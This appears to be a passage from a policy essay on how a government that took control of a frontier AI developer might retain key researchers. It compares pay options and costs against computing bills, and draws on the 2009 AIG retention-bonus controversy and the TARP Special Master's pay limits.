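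Part of the award could be tied to milestones the state wants, such as a model passing an outside security test, or the researcher documenting her system and training a successor. This is easier to defend in public than paying someone merely to stay. But people work towards whatever the contract measures. If a team loses its bonus when its model fails a safety test, it has a reason to choose easy tests and keep quiet about awkward results, so people with no share in the award would have to set the tests. Paying a researcher to hand over her work also rewards her for making herself replaceable, which is a problem if the state wants to keep her for ten years, though not if it needs her for only one.

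**Shadow shares** are promises of cash that rise and fall with an outside index, such as a basket of listed AI and chip companies. They would let the researcher's pay keep up with what she could earn elsewhere, even if her employer's shares no longer traded. They would also give her a conflict of interest, because she would gain whenever her employer's competitors did well. If she found a danger common to all frontier models, publishing it could cut her pay. A broad stock-market index would reduce that conflict but follow AI pay less closely. The cost to the state would also be open-ended. If it replaced Anthropic's $85 billion of unvested stock units with shadow shares and the index rose by half, it would owe about $42 billion more. Capping the payout would limit the cost but make the shares less attractive.

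The state could pay the $4 million at the start and claw it back if she left early. The money would be hard to recover, since she might have spent it and would have paid close to half of it in tax. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also restricts contracts that make workers repay money when they leave. It exempts some sign-on bonuses, but probably not an advance to existing staff. Clawbacks make more sense as a penalty for serious misconduct, such as hiding test results. Even then, the threat could discourage people from admitting honest mistakes.

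If the company survives outside state control, it can lend staff to a public project on leave with a right of return, while their shares continue to vest. Staff risk little by going. The drawback is divided loyalty, because someone who expects to return in two years has good reason not to upset her future managers. This arrangement also doesn't work if the state has taken over the whole company, since there would be no separate employer to return to.

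American companies lent staff to the government in this way during both world wars. Business executives came to Washington to help run war production and were paid a nominal dollar a year, because the law generally barred agencies from accepting unpaid work. Many of these "dollar-a-year men" stayed on their companies' payrolls. The government gained experienced managers for almost nothing, but in January 1942 a Senate committee led by Harry Truman attacked the practice, doubting that men who depended on company salaries would make decisions their companies disliked. Donald Nelson, the head of war production, replied that he needed the men and that many could not meet their mortgages and other commitments on government pay. The committee reluctantly gave way.

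The modern ban on outside pay for federal employees exempts people who serve without government pay, so a company could still lend a few staff to the government on these terms. Truman's objection would be stronger for AI. A wartime executive could usually leave decisions about his own firm to a colleague, but there are so few frontier developers that almost every important decision at a public AI project would affect the company lending the staff or one of its direct competitors.

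### What retention would cost

The cost of a pay plan depends heavily on how many people it covers. A narrow plan might pay 300 key staff $5 million a year each, or $1.5 billion in total. A broad plan might give 5,000 staff $1.5 million each, OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025, for a total of $7.5 billion. Salaries for 5,000 people would add $2 billion to either plan, assuming an average of $400,000, which is probably generous.

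Computing bills vary even more than the two plans do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). In a July presentation, OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, an average of $171 billion a year, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Anthropic spends less, with computing and infrastructure costs of $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

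| Computing bill | Yearly amount | 300 staff at $5 million | 5,000 staff at $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 doubled | $17.9 billion | 8% | 42% |
| OpenAI, expected in 2026 | $50 billion | 3% | 15% |
| OpenAI, projected average for 2026–2030 | $171 billion | 1% | 4% |

The narrow plan would cost little on any of these measures. The broad plan's cost is harder to dismiss, at least for now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) puts the company's personnel costs for the first half of 2026 at $3.152 billion, or 35% of its computing spending. That share will probably fall, given the company's computing commitments. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reported commitments of more than half a trillion dollars in September, and Mowshowitz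 put them at roughly $800 billion a month later.

Replacing shares with cash also changes who pays. When a company grants stock, its other shareholders bear the cost through dilution, and the company keeps its cash. A state that matched that pay in cash would have to find the money each year. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), and paying for the broad plan in cash would raise that by about a sixth. Anthropic could manage more easily. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand at the company before its listing, enough to fund either plan for years without money from Congress, unless its computing commitments used up the cash first.

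Supporters of market pay would compare these sums with the cost of delay. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI's computing costs about $137 million a day, so the narrow plan costs as much as 11 days of computing and the broad plan as much as 55. If losing 300 key people would waste more than 11 days of computing a year, the narrow plan pays for itself. This overstates the case somewhat, because many of the machines serve existing customers and would keep earning money. If only half the computing went into building new models, the narrow plan would have to save 22 days. That still seems likely, because these are the people who know how to train the next model.

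### Who counts as key

The figure of 300 is an assumption, though jhallard uses a similar one, describing a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. A developer could identify such people by asking which work would stop if someone left tomorrow, and how long a replacement would take to learn it. Job titles would be a poor guide, because an engineer who keeps the training computers running may be harder to replace than a famous scientist. The people who protect the weights from theft would also matter a great deal to a state.

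Only the company's managers could say which staff are most important, but they would have favourites and would probably include themselves. Officials could ask several managers separately and have an outside panel compare the answers. They should be wary of treating job offers as proof of importance, because that would give staff a reason to seek offers.

Another problem with a narrow list is its effect on the staff left off it. If it covered 300 of 5,000 staff, the other 94% would learn that the state did not consider them key. Someone just off the list might do nearly the same work as someone just on it and receive $5 million a year less. The list would almost certainly leak, and rivals could then recruit from the next few hundred people, who would be the natural replacements for anyone on the list who left. If staff left off the list had also lost most of their shares, the developer might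 keep its leading researchers but lose the teams that run their experiments.

Paying staff in tiers would reduce the problem at moderate cost. If 300 people received $5 million a year, another 1,000 received $1 million and the remaining 3,700 received $250,000, the total would be about $3.4 billion a year. That is less than half the cost of the broad plan and 7% of OpenAI's computing bill for 2026. The example researcher might land in the middle tier. Her $1 million would equal the yearly value of her shares when the company granted them, but only half their yearly value today, so she could still earn more at a rival with a rising share price.

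The list might also need to shrink over time. Every frontier developer is trying to automate its own research, and jhallard suspects this makes employees' leverage a "depreciating asset". A five-year award could pay a great deal for skills the developer no longer needed in the third year. Two-year awards would fit better, though the state would have to bargain again with whoever was still essential, and a smaller group might ask for more.

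## Whether the public will accept high pay: the AIG bonuses of 2009

Voters and Congress might reject a retention plan for key AI staff even if the developer could easily afford it. In March 2009, the insurer AIG, which the US government controlled, paid about 400 people retention awards averaging just over $400,000. Six days later, the House of Representatives voted to tax most of the money away.

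### The contracts and the rescue

The awards went to staff at AIG Financial Products, a unit that traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bond price. Its most damaging contracts were credit default swaps, in which AIG promised to cover buyers' losses if particular investments went bad. Many of those investments depended on American mortgages and lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed.

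The unit had deferred much of its staff's pay and tied it to profits, so its losses were removing their financial incentive to stay. In December 2007, managers drew up a retention plan to replace that incentive. By March 2009, staff had lost about $790 million in future pay, according to *Extent of Federal Agencies' Oversight of AIG Compensation Varied* (2009), an audit by the special inspector general for TARP. An AI developer that paid its staff in shares would face much the same problem if those shares collapsed.

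jespirals (2009), in *The White Paper on AIGFP*, reposted AIG's own analysis of the plan. It guaranteed senior managers 75% of their expected 2007 pay in both 2008 and 2009, and everyone else the full amount. Staff had to work until set payment dates, but AIG still owed the money to anyone it dismissed without cause. Further losses could cancel part of each award. AIG offered these terms in early 2008, when it was still an ordinary private company.

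On 16 September 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government received a 79.9% stake. Without that help, AIG would have defaulted on more than $100 billion of debt and on derivatives covering more than $2 trillion, according to *Millstein Testimony before Congressional Oversight Panel* (2010). In November, the Treasury invested another $40 billion from TARP and limited the pay of 57 senior AIG executives. None of the 57 was in the Financial Products plan, so the limits did not affect it.

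### What officials knew

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which managed the loan, knew about the plan early. AIG explained its structure to one official there at the end of September 2008 and gave another the totals on 1 October. A wider group heard the amounts on 11 November. They had other worries, such as whether AIG could repay its loan and whether the plan might tempt traders to put off selling assets at a loss.

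On 28 February 2009, New York Fed officials emailed the Treasury's lawyers the amounts and dates of the awards, which they warned would "not be easy for Treasury and the Fed to defend". A Treasury official later told the auditors that the email had not prompted concern there. Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, heard about the awards on 10 March, three days before AIG paid them. He had run the New York Fed until January, but SIGTARP found no sign that he had known the details earlier.

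Even AIG's headquarters did not fully understand what the company owed its staff. AIG had about 630 pay plans and 60 payroll systems, and many units set pay without headquarters' approval. The Treasury did no broad review of its own and relied on information from the New York Fed. Neil Barofsky, the special inspector general, said there had been "virtually none" of the continuing oversight one would expect from the Treasury, according to Central Banking's *Barofsky*.

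SIGTARP thought the Treasury might have missed a chance to avoid the controversy. The Treasury was about to offer AIG another $30 billion, and could have made renegotiating the awards a condition of the money. SIGTARP recommended that the Treasury review a company's obligations, including politically awkward ones, before taking a large stake in it.

However, AIG's chief executive, Edward Liddy, said the company had disclosed the plan in its public filings. Paul Kanjorski, who chaired the House subcommittee that later questioned Liddy, had urged him about two months earlier to stop the payments if he could. A government that took over an AI developer could avoid this mistake fairly easily by reading the developer's award agreements first.

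### Who received the money

AIG paid about $168 million in bonuses on Friday 13 March 2009. The amounts ranged from $700 for a file administrator to more than $4 million for an executive vice president. A kitchen assistant received $7,700. About 62% of the unit's employees received more than $100,000.

Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, published higher figures four days later. He wrote to Congress that the top recipient got more than $6.4 million and that 73 people got at least $1 million each, according to excerpts in beSpacific's *NY AG Cuomo Releases Details on AIG Bonuses to Financial Services Committee*. Cuomo was probably counting each person's whole award for 2008. AIG had already paid 30% of the awards in December, and the remaining 70% of $6.4 million is about $4.5 million, which matches the auditors' figure. If he was, fewer than 73 people received at least $1 million in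 March.

*Cuomo* (Los Angeles Times, 2009) reported that eleven of the 73 no longer worked for AIG. This made the payments look absurd, since AIG had justified them as a way to keep staff. Liddy explained that each person had agreed to close down a particular set of trades. Someone who did this well had earned the award, even if their job then disappeared. This is a sensible way to pay people to wind down a business, but it was misleading to call the awards "retention" payments.

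### The case for paying

Liddy had come out of retirement at the government's request to run AIG for a dollar a year. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2009) on 18 March, he called the payments distasteful and said he would never have approved the contracts. He had honoured them mainly because of the risk of not paying. The unit still had derivatives covering $1.6 trillion, down from $2.7 trillion at the start of 2008, and someone had to manage them every day. He thought paying $165 million, the figure most people used for the awards, was "a good trade" given the size of that portfolio and the roughly $80 billion that AIG owed the government.

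AIG's analysis describes what could have gone wrong. The unit's traders had to constantly adjust its hedges, which were trades meant to offset its losses. Without hedges, a move of one-hundredth of a percentage point in interest rates could change the value of the interest-rate trades alone by $700 million, more than four times the cost of the awards.

Departures could also put AIG in default. If the senior managers of AIG's French bank resigned, the French regulator could appoint its own manager, and the appointment would count as a default under contracts covering $234 billion. Many other contracts let AIG's trading partners cancel if it missed payments of more than $25 million, and one cancellation could set off others.

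Geithner and Lawrence Summers, President Obama's chief economic adviser, relied more on the law. In *Treasury Department Releases Text of Letter From Secretary Geithner to Hill Leadership*, Geithner (2009) told Congress that he had strongly protested the payments to Liddy, but that the Treasury's lawyers agreed they would be legally difficult to stop. If AIG had withheld them, it might have owed double the amount plus legal fees under Connecticut law. In ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript* (2009), Summers said that the government "cannot just abrogate contracts". He added that AIG had to be able to function if taxpayers were to get their money back.

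### The case against paying

Critics objected first that AIG was paying bonuses to employees of Financial Products, which had sold the swaps that accounted for about $19 billion of the nearly $25 billion AIG lost in the third quarter of 2008. Liddy replied that the people mainly responsible had left, and that most of those who remained worked on other kinds of trades.

Critics also doubted that AIG had to honour the contracts in full. Kanjorski said AIG could have refused to pay and told the staff to sue. Salon's *The sanctity of AIG's contracts* (2009) pointed out that the car workers' union had accepted cuts to bonuses and pay rises at the Detroit carmakers only a month earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the union agreed to those cuts, but AIG had also negotiated with its staff. According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), it had persuaded many of the unit's employees to accept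 almost no salary in 2009 in exchange for their awards.

Liddy himself weakened the legal defence when he told the hearing that AIG was not paying the unit's former leaders "despite what the contracts say". AIG claimed in its analysis that it had tried to restructure the 2008 awards and failed, partly because of tax rules. But SIGTARP found no initial effort to negotiate reductions. Several sets of lawyers concluded that the contracts were binding, and they were probably right, but binding contracts can still be renegotiated, and the government had a great deal of leverage.

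Michael Capuano, a congressman from Massachusetts, argued that Wall Street was full of unemployed people who could do the same work. Liddy agreed that his staff were not the only people capable of it, but said the trades were complicated and all different, so nobody would be ready to manage them if the staff walked out. Brad Sherman of California said that regulators employed experts on credit default swaps for $100,000 to $150,000 a year without retention bonuses. This shows that such knowledge was available at that price, but gives little indication of how quickly a newcomer could take over AIG's trades.

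### What happened to the portfolio

The portfolio shrank to about $1.3 trillion by the end of June 2009 and to roughly $350 billion by the end of 2010. The Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012, and the government as a whole got back more than it had put in. The disaster Liddy feared did not happen, but AIG had paid the March awards, so this outcome does not show whether refusing to pay them would have caused it.

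The months after the payments are a better test, because staff could no longer be confident of receiving the second round, due in March 2010. Company officials told SIGTARP that Financial Products and other units had suffered hundreds of resignations, and that competitors were recruiting AIG's people. This counts against the claim that the staff had nowhere to go, although AIG's managers wanted more freedom over pay and so had a reason to stress the resignations. Financial Products kept closing its trades despite the departures, so the warnings that departures could bring down the company look somewhat exaggerated, though the people who stayed still had a large payment to wait for.

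The $1.6 trillion figure also made the danger sound greater than it was. It was the notional amount, the sum used to calculate payments under the contracts, and AIG could not plausibly have lost anything close to that much. Liddy expected the wind-down to cost perhaps a couple of billion dollars. By then the worst of the swaps had mostly gone, largely because a New York Fed vehicle had bought the underlying investments from AIG's trading partners, who cancelled their swaps in return. Public money had therefore removed much of the risk that people might have credited the retained traders with removing.

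The awards could still have been worth the cost. If losing the staff would have raised the cost of a $2 billion wind-down by a tenth, or $200 million, paying them $165 million to stay would have saved money. The argument is stronger for an AI developer. AIG needed its traders for only two or three years, to close a business during the worst job market for bankers in decades. A state that took over an AI developer would probably want its researchers to keep building, and rivals would be competing to hire them.

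### The public reaction

News of the AIG bonuses broke over the weekend of 14 and 15 March 2009. *Outraged Americans Want AIG Bonus Money Recovered* (Morales, 2009) reports a Gallup poll taken on Tuesday 17 March. A second Gallup poll, described in *AIG, Congress, Geithner Target of Bonus Backlash*, followed the next weekend, as did CBS News' *AIG Bonuses, the President and Congress* (2009).

| Opinion | Share of adults | Poll |
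|---|---|---|
| Personally outraged by the bonuses | 59% | Morales, 17 March |
| Government should block or recover the money | 76% | Morales, 17 March |
| AIG should return all the money | 69% | Gallup, 21–22 March |
| AIG could have found a way not to pay | 83% | CBS News, 20–22 March |
| Banks do not need large bonuses to hire and keep experts | 71% | CBS News, 20–22 March |
| No employee of a bailed-out company should get a bonus | 65% | CBS News, 20–22 March |

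Republicans were nearly as angry as Democrats. CBS told people about AIG's legal argument before asking whether the company had to pay, and only 13% accepted the argument. The polls may overstate the anger somewhat, because they described the recipients as "executives" and did not mention that they included clerks and a kitchen assistant.

People agreed much less about the remedy. In the CBS poll, 51% approved of a 90% tax on the bonuses of high earners at bailed-out firms and 44% disapproved. When Gallup offered several ways to recover the money, only 25% chose a new tax law, and about as many preferred asking staff to return the money voluntarily.

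Some of the anger took the form of threats. At the hearing, Liddy read out a message calling for executives and their families to be executed with piano wire. Another writer wanted the names of executives' children and where they lived. Cuomo had subpoenaed a list of the recipients and threatened to take AIG to court if it did not comply by the end of Thursday 19 March, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Lawmakers OK Bonus Bill (With Text)* (2009). Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, also asked for the names and would not promise to keep them confidential. Liddy said he intended to comply with the subpoena but feared for his employees' safety.

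The House voted on a bill to tax the bonuses that same Thursday. *Additional Tax on Bonuses Received from Certain TARP Recipients* (2009), a summary of the bill, describes a 90% tax on bonuses paid since the start of the year by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and companies that had received more than $5 billion from TARP. People with incomes below $250,000 were exempt. The bill also exempted any bonus returned within the year, which put pressure on staff to give the money back.

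The House passed the bill by 328 votes to 93, according to the Congressional Record's *Taxing Executive Bonuses Paid by Companies Receiving TARP Assistance* (2009). ProPublica's *House Vote 143* shows that nearly all Democrats supported it, while Republicans split 85 to 87. The Washington Times (2009) reported that supporters dismissed doubts about whether the tax was constitutional. Senior senators from both parties proposed a different version, and the Senate never passed the tax.

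Almost every researcher at a frontier AI developer would exceed the same income threshold, many of them on salary alone. The AIG bill never became law, but it shows how quickly one chamber of Congress can turn against awards that the government's own lawyers consider binding.

### Returned money and a resignation

On the morning of the hearing, Liddy asked everyone who had received more than $100,000 to return at least half. He predicted that most would return the money "with their resignations". By the end of August, staff had promised to repay about $45 million and had repaid about $19 million, or 11% of the March total. Some of those who had promised to repay money had left, and others were waiting to see whether AIG would pay the second round.

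The Treasury also made AIG agree to repay $165 million over five years. This let the government say that taxpayers would recover the money, but because it owned almost four-fifths of the company, it bore most of the cost of the repayment itself.

The best-known protest from a recipient was the resignation letter of Jake DeSantis, an executive vice president in the unit, which the New York Times published on 25 March. In *AIG Financial Products Employee's Public Resignation Letter*, DeSantis (2009) wrote that he had worked in the commodity and equity divisions and had no part in the credit default swaps, which he said involved only a handful of the unit's 400 staff. He had accepted a salary of $1 and spent long hours dismantling the company, according to Marketplace's *Dear Mr. Liddy* (2009), and AIG had repeatedly assured him that he would receive his award.

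*Power Point* (Shambora, 2009) quotes DeSantis comparing the staff to a plumber who fixes the pipes before "a careless electrician" burns down the house. DeSantis planned to donate whatever he kept after tax. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal Inside the AIG Wagon-Circling* (2009) put his award at $742,006.40 after tax and objected that taxpayers had paid it.

DeSantis was right that the public was blaming him for other people's mistakes. But a plumber whose customer goes bankrupt often doesn't get paid, and Liddy admitted that without public money the recipients probably would not have received their awards. DeSantis's letter also shows how a retention award can backfire. He had stayed for a year partly because of the promise, but resigned within two weeks of the payment because of how AIG and the politicians had treated him.

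AIG still owed about $198 million for the second round. The Special Master, who by then oversaw pay at rescued firms, told the company to reduce that amount. In February 2010, AIG paid about $100 million to people who had agreed to take roughly 10% to 20% less than their contracts promised. Politicians criticized the payment, but the reaction was much milder than in 2009. The public already knew about the awards, and the staff had accepted a cut. AIG might have gotten a similar deal a year earlier.

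### What made people angry

Several causes of the anger overlapped at AIG, and not all of them would apply to a government-controlled AI developer.

The amounts would be a bigger problem at an AI developer than they were at AIG. The plan to pay 300 people $5 million each a year would cost about nine times as much as AIG's March payments, and each person would get about 12 times the average AIG payment. At the listing price, Anthropic's unvested stock units were worth about 500 times AIG's March payments. High pay bothers many people even without a bailout. In Gallup's *Most Americans Favor Gov't. Action to Limit Executive Pay*, from later in 2009, 59% of Americans supported government limits on executive pay, though memories of AIG probably influenced their answers.

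The public seems to have cared more about whether the recipients were to blame for AIG's troubles than about the total paid. AIG also had retention plans worth about $617 million for staff outside Financial Products, with awards of up to $4 million. These plans attracted far less attention, although about $250 million was due before June 2009. Their smaller average award, about $130,000, may also help explain this. Capuano told Liddy that he did not oppose bonuses in general, only those for people who had helped cause the problem, especially when taxpayers paid.

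If the state took over a successful AI developer, its staff would not have ruined the company, but people who had lost their jobs to AI might still blame them. Members of Congress repeatedly compared AIG's traders with constituents who were losing jobs and homes, and a similar comparison with AI researchers would be easy to make. The staff would be in a worse position if the state had rescued the developer from bankruptcy, as Schneier and Sanders imagine, or taken it over after a serious accident.

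The AIG payments were harder to defend because the politicians who might have explained them learned about them at the same time as the public. A law putting an AI developer under government control could avoid this by specifying the number, amounts and dates of the awards in advance. Opponents would then have more time to attack the plan, and Congress might reject it. But members who had voted for the awards would find it harder to say they were surprised when the company paid them.

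**Public money** is probably the hardest of these to avoid. Almost two-thirds of Americans opposed bonuses for anyone at a bailed-out company, even junior staff. Jeb Hensarling, a Texas Republican, told Liddy that AIG's use of its own money was its own business, but that its use of taxpayers' money was Congress's business. A profitable developer could say that its customers paid for the awards. That argument would be weaker if the public owned half the shares, since the public would then bear half the cost. It would fail if Congress appropriated the money for the awards.

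**The word "bonus"** suggested a reward for good work. Hensarling said that in his years in business, people got bonuses when both they and the company had done exceptionally well. The AIG awards were closer to guaranteed wages, and the person who reposted AIG's analysis complained that staff had relied on lump sums as part of their normal pay. AIG had called them retention awards from the beginning, but people still called them bonuses, including Geithner and at times Liddy, so a new name would probably not help an AI developer much.

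Letting staff keep their existing shares might help more, because replacing the shares with cash creates a list of names and amounts that a newspaper can print. If cash is the only option, awards tied to results would be easier to defend. Hensarling suggested doubling AIG's bonuses if taxpayers got all their money back and paying nothing if they did not. Liddy called the idea interesting but doubted that it was in taxpayers' interest.

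## Whether pay limits drive staff away: the rescued firms of 2009–2012

From June 2009, the Special Master decided what the best-paid people at seven rescued firms could earn. The firms warned him repeatedly that those people would leave. Five months after his first rulings, about 85% of the people covered at the five firms still under his control had stayed. This offers only limited reassurance about putting AI researchers on civil service pay, mainly because the Special Master usually approved pay close to what similar firms offered.

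### The law and the Treasury rule

Section 111 of the law that created TARP in October 2008 dealt with pay. At first it only restricted severance payments to senior executives, let firms recover bonuses based on false accounts, and discouraged pay that rewarded excessive risk. After banks that had taken public money paid billions of dollars in bonuses for 2008, Congress rewrote the section in the economic stimulus law of 17 February 2009.

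The new version banned bonuses, retention awards and other incentive pay for between one and 25 of a firm's best-paid employees, depending on how much aid the firm had received. Firms could still grant these employees long-term restricted stock worth up to a third of their total pay, but the stock could not fully vest until the firm repaid its aid. The ban also exempted anything a firm owed under a written employment contract signed by 11 February 2009, so it did not stop AIG's payments in March.

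Congress set no limit on salaries in the stimulus law. According to Katten's *Treasury Releases TARP Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance Guidance* (2009), a law firm's note, salary and restricted stock were the only forms of pay that the law clearly still allowed these employees. A firm could therefore make up for a lost bonus by raising someone's salary, even though the law was meant to restrain high pay. President Obama had announced a $500,000 limit on cash salaries at the most heavily aided firms two weeks before the law was enacted, but neither the law nor the Treasury's later rule included it.

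The limits applied to banks that had already taken TARP money as well as to new applicants, according to Mondaq's *Stimulus Package Imposes Stringent Limits on Executive Compensation for TARP Participants*. They ended for each bank when it repaid the money.

In June 2009, the Treasury Department's *TARP Standards for Compensation and Corporate Governance* put the law into effect as 31 C.F.R. Part 30. The rule created the post of Special Master to oversee pay at the firms that had received "exceptional" aid: AIG, Bank of America, Citigroup, General Motors, Chrysler, and the carmakers' lending companies, GMAC (later called Ally) and Chrysler Financial. The Special Master could not set pay at the more than 700 other institutions that had taken TARP money.

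The Treasury gave the job to Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks. At each firm he set the pay of the "top 25", the five senior executives and the 20 next-best-paid employees. For the next 75, he approved only the structure of their pay. Any structure that paid up to $500,000 a year, not counting long-term restricted stock, was approved automatically. The system therefore covered at most 700 people, at firms that employed hundreds of thousands.

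The rule told Feinberg to discourage excessive risk, reward performance and keep pay in line with that for similar jobs elsewhere. It also told him to keep the firms competitive enough to repay taxpayers. He considered these principles inherently inconsistent, according to SIGTARP's *The Special Master's Determinations for Executive Compensation of Companies Receiving Exceptional Assistance* (2012). Congress and the Treasury had made it clear to him that repayment came first when the principles conflicted, which gave the firms a good argument whenever they wanted to pay someone more.

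### How Feinberg built a pay package

Feinberg first set each person's total pay, generally at or below the median for similar jobs at comparable firms. He then set the cash portion, normally no more than $500,000 a year unless the firm showed "good cause" for more. The rest came in shares. Some were long-term restricted stock, which the law allowed, with performance conditions attached. The others were "stock salary", which avoided the ban on bonuses because it was legally salary. Employees received stock salary every payday and owned it at once, but they could generally cash it in only in thirds, after two, three and four years.

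The second-largest package that Feinberg approved at AIG in October 2009 was worth $7.14 million. SIGTARP does not name the executive. On Feinberg's usual terms, it would have worked like this:

| Part of the package | Amount | When the executive could cash it in | If the executive resigned after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash salary | $450,000 | During the year | It stopped |
| Stock salary | $4,691,667 | In thirds, after two, three and four years | The executive kept it |
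| Long-term restricted stock | $2,000,000 | After at least two years' service, in stages as AIG repaid its aid | The executive lost it |

Only 6% of the package was cash. Stock salary delayed payment without requiring executives to stay, like the lock-up after a stock-market listing. Feinberg told Congress that it would encourage them to stay, because they would benefit if the company became profitable. But they already owned the shares, so they would benefit equally if they left. Of the $7.14 million, only the $2 million in restricted stock gave this executive a reason not to resign.

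AIG also argued that its shares were essentially worthless, and senior Treasury officials had doubts about them too. Jim Millstein, who ran AIG's restructuring for the Treasury, helped design an alternative tied to the book value of four AIG subsidiaries. Feinberg approved it for six people, including the executive in the example. AIG's new chief executive, Robert Benmosche, objected that subsidiaries were already hoarding cash the parent company needed, and that this form of pay would encourage them to continue. In December 2009, Feinberg replaced it with ordinary AIG shares. Shadow shares at an AI developer could create a similar incentive if they followed the value of one division.

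News reports in October 2009 put the average cuts at about 90% of cash pay and half of total pay. Feinberg (2010), in *Final Report of Special Master Kenneth R. Feinberg*, calls the cuts substantial but gives no percentages. Much of the cut in cash came from moving pay into shares. Some salaries rose under the $500,000 limit. Certain Citigroup employees, for example, had earned salaries of about $200,000 plus large cash bonuses, and Feinberg's staff feared they would leave if their salaries stayed the same and they had to wait years for the rest of their pay.

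Old contracts also weakened the cuts. Feinberg could not cancel awards that firms had promised before February 2009, so he asked the firms to convert them into shares. Bank of America and Citigroup agreed to convert the part that took an employee's cash above $500,000, but AIG refused. The 13 AIG employees in the October ruling were due $6.5 million in cash salaries and another $22.2 million under old contracts, so more than three-quarters of their cash came from awards Feinberg could not cancel.

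Feinberg could take the old awards into account when he set new pay. Five of the 13 employees worked at AIG Financial Products, the unit at the centre of the bonus scandal, and were due awards of up to about $4.7 million. He froze their salaries at 2007 levels, between $100,000 and $177,799, and gave them no shares. Benmosche told SIGTARP that AIG had succeeded in keeping all the retention payments and that the penalty was "very low salaries".

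### Exceptions and pressure

Over three years, Feinberg and his successor, Patricia Geoghegan, approved pay packages of $5 million or more for 49 people. Half of the 137 packages in the 2009 rulings were below $1 million, compared with only 27 of the 98 in 2011. The number of people exempted from the $500,000 cash limit rose from 10 in 2009 to 22 in each of the next two years. By 2011, 11 of General Motors' top 25 employees had an exception.

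These exceptions were often poorly justified. Feinberg said he judged each case on the evidence, but his office told General Motors how many people it could pay more than $500,000 and let the company choose them. The only recorded justification for some 2011 salaries was "Critical to Turnaround" or "No Change". His office also did not keep full records of the market data it used for its medians, so SIGTARP could not check whether it had applied them consistently.

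AIG pushed hardest for higher pay, and Feinberg said it caused 80% of his headaches in 2009. That year it asked for cash raises of 20% to 129% for one group of its top employees and 84% to 550% for another. It wanted to compare itself with Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, and to treat the heads of its subsidiaries as chief executives. Feinberg rejected most of this but approved a $3 million cash salary for Benmosche.

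Feinberg also felt pressure from inside the Treasury. Officials reminded him that AIG owed the government far more than the pay in dispute. Millstein warned him that AIG risked a credit downgrade if it lost its chief financial officer, David Herzog. Feinberg made some concession on Herzog's pay, and Herzog stayed. Feinberg insisted that nobody had overruled him, but SIGTARP concluded that he could not effectively limit excessive pay because the goal of repayment gave the firms so much leverage.

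SIGTARP is probably too harsh in treating large packages as a failure in themselves. If AIG really would have lost its credit rating had Herzog left, paying him more was cheap. But when Feinberg set cash salaries, he considered the risk that someone would leave, so he relaxed the limits most for the people who seemed most likely to leave. That makes it hard to learn much from the number of people who stayed, because his record cannot show how many would have left if he had refused these concessions.

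Feinberg's use of the median also kept the firms from paying far less than their competitors, which was the most obvious danger. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011), which Congress set up to monitor TARP, thought the median an appealing middle ground but found no evidence that it was the right level. Kevin Murphy, an economist who advised Feinberg, suggested that it might be too low to attract executives to a troubled firm. SIGTARP worried that it might be too high, since Feinberg's office had no documented research on what bankrupt firms paid. In 2013, Geoghegan was still defending AIG's pay by noting that its top 25 employees averaged the 48th percentile, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Exec bonuses under TARP take fire* (2013).

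### Who stayed and who left

Feinberg's office compared the people covered by its October 2009 rulings with those still at the same firms for its next rulings, in March 2010. SIGTARP published the figures for the five firms that had not yet escaped his control:

| Firm | Covered in October 2009 | Still there in 2010 | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler | 25 | 23 | 92% |
| General Motors | 22 | 20 | 91% |
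| Ally | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| Chrysler Financial | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| AIG | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| Total | 104 | 88 | 85% |

Feinberg treated this as proof that the firms had exaggerated. He told the Congressional Oversight Panel he had heard repeatedly that top people would leave, perhaps even for China, but that they were still there. In his final report, he advised "some skepticism" towards claims that restructuring pay drives executives away.

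SIGTARP replied that the figure meant little. It left out Bank of America and Citigroup, which had repaid their exceptional aid, and everyone who had resigned before October 2009. The rule drew each firm's top 25 from the people it employed on the first day of the year. By the time Feinberg ruled, AIG and Bank of America each had only 13 of theirs left.

Measured from the start of 2009, the five firms kept 88 of 125 people, or 70%, and AIG kept only eight of 25. The pay limits cannot explain all the departures. AIG was breaking itself up, the public was furious with its staff, and some of those who left were probably people their employers were willing to lose. But the new law banned most bonuses from February, so some people may well have left because they expected the limits.

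Even the 85% retention rate may not be high. It covers only five months, and at that pace the firms would have lost about a third of these people in a year. The pace might not have lasted, because people in finance often change jobs around the new year. SIGTARP gives no departure rate for similar firms without pay limits, so it is unclear how much of the turnover was unusual.

The clearest case of someone leaving because of the limits is Anastasia Kelly, AIG's general counsel, who resigned at the end of 2009 over the cut to her pay. Citigroup's chief executive, Vikram Pandit, said the restrictions might have contributed to some departures from the bank's top tiers, but another Citigroup official said only a few of its top 25 had left.

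Turnover figures also exclude people who never applied. A General Motors executive told SIGTARP that some candidates for chief financial officer had declined interviews because of the pay rules, and that protests at executives' homes had deterred others. Benmosche thought AIG could lose employees' "hearts and minds" even if they stayed. Both men wanted looser rules, so their accounts are not neutral. Still, Benmosche's worry matches the slowdown in jhallard's imagined takeover.

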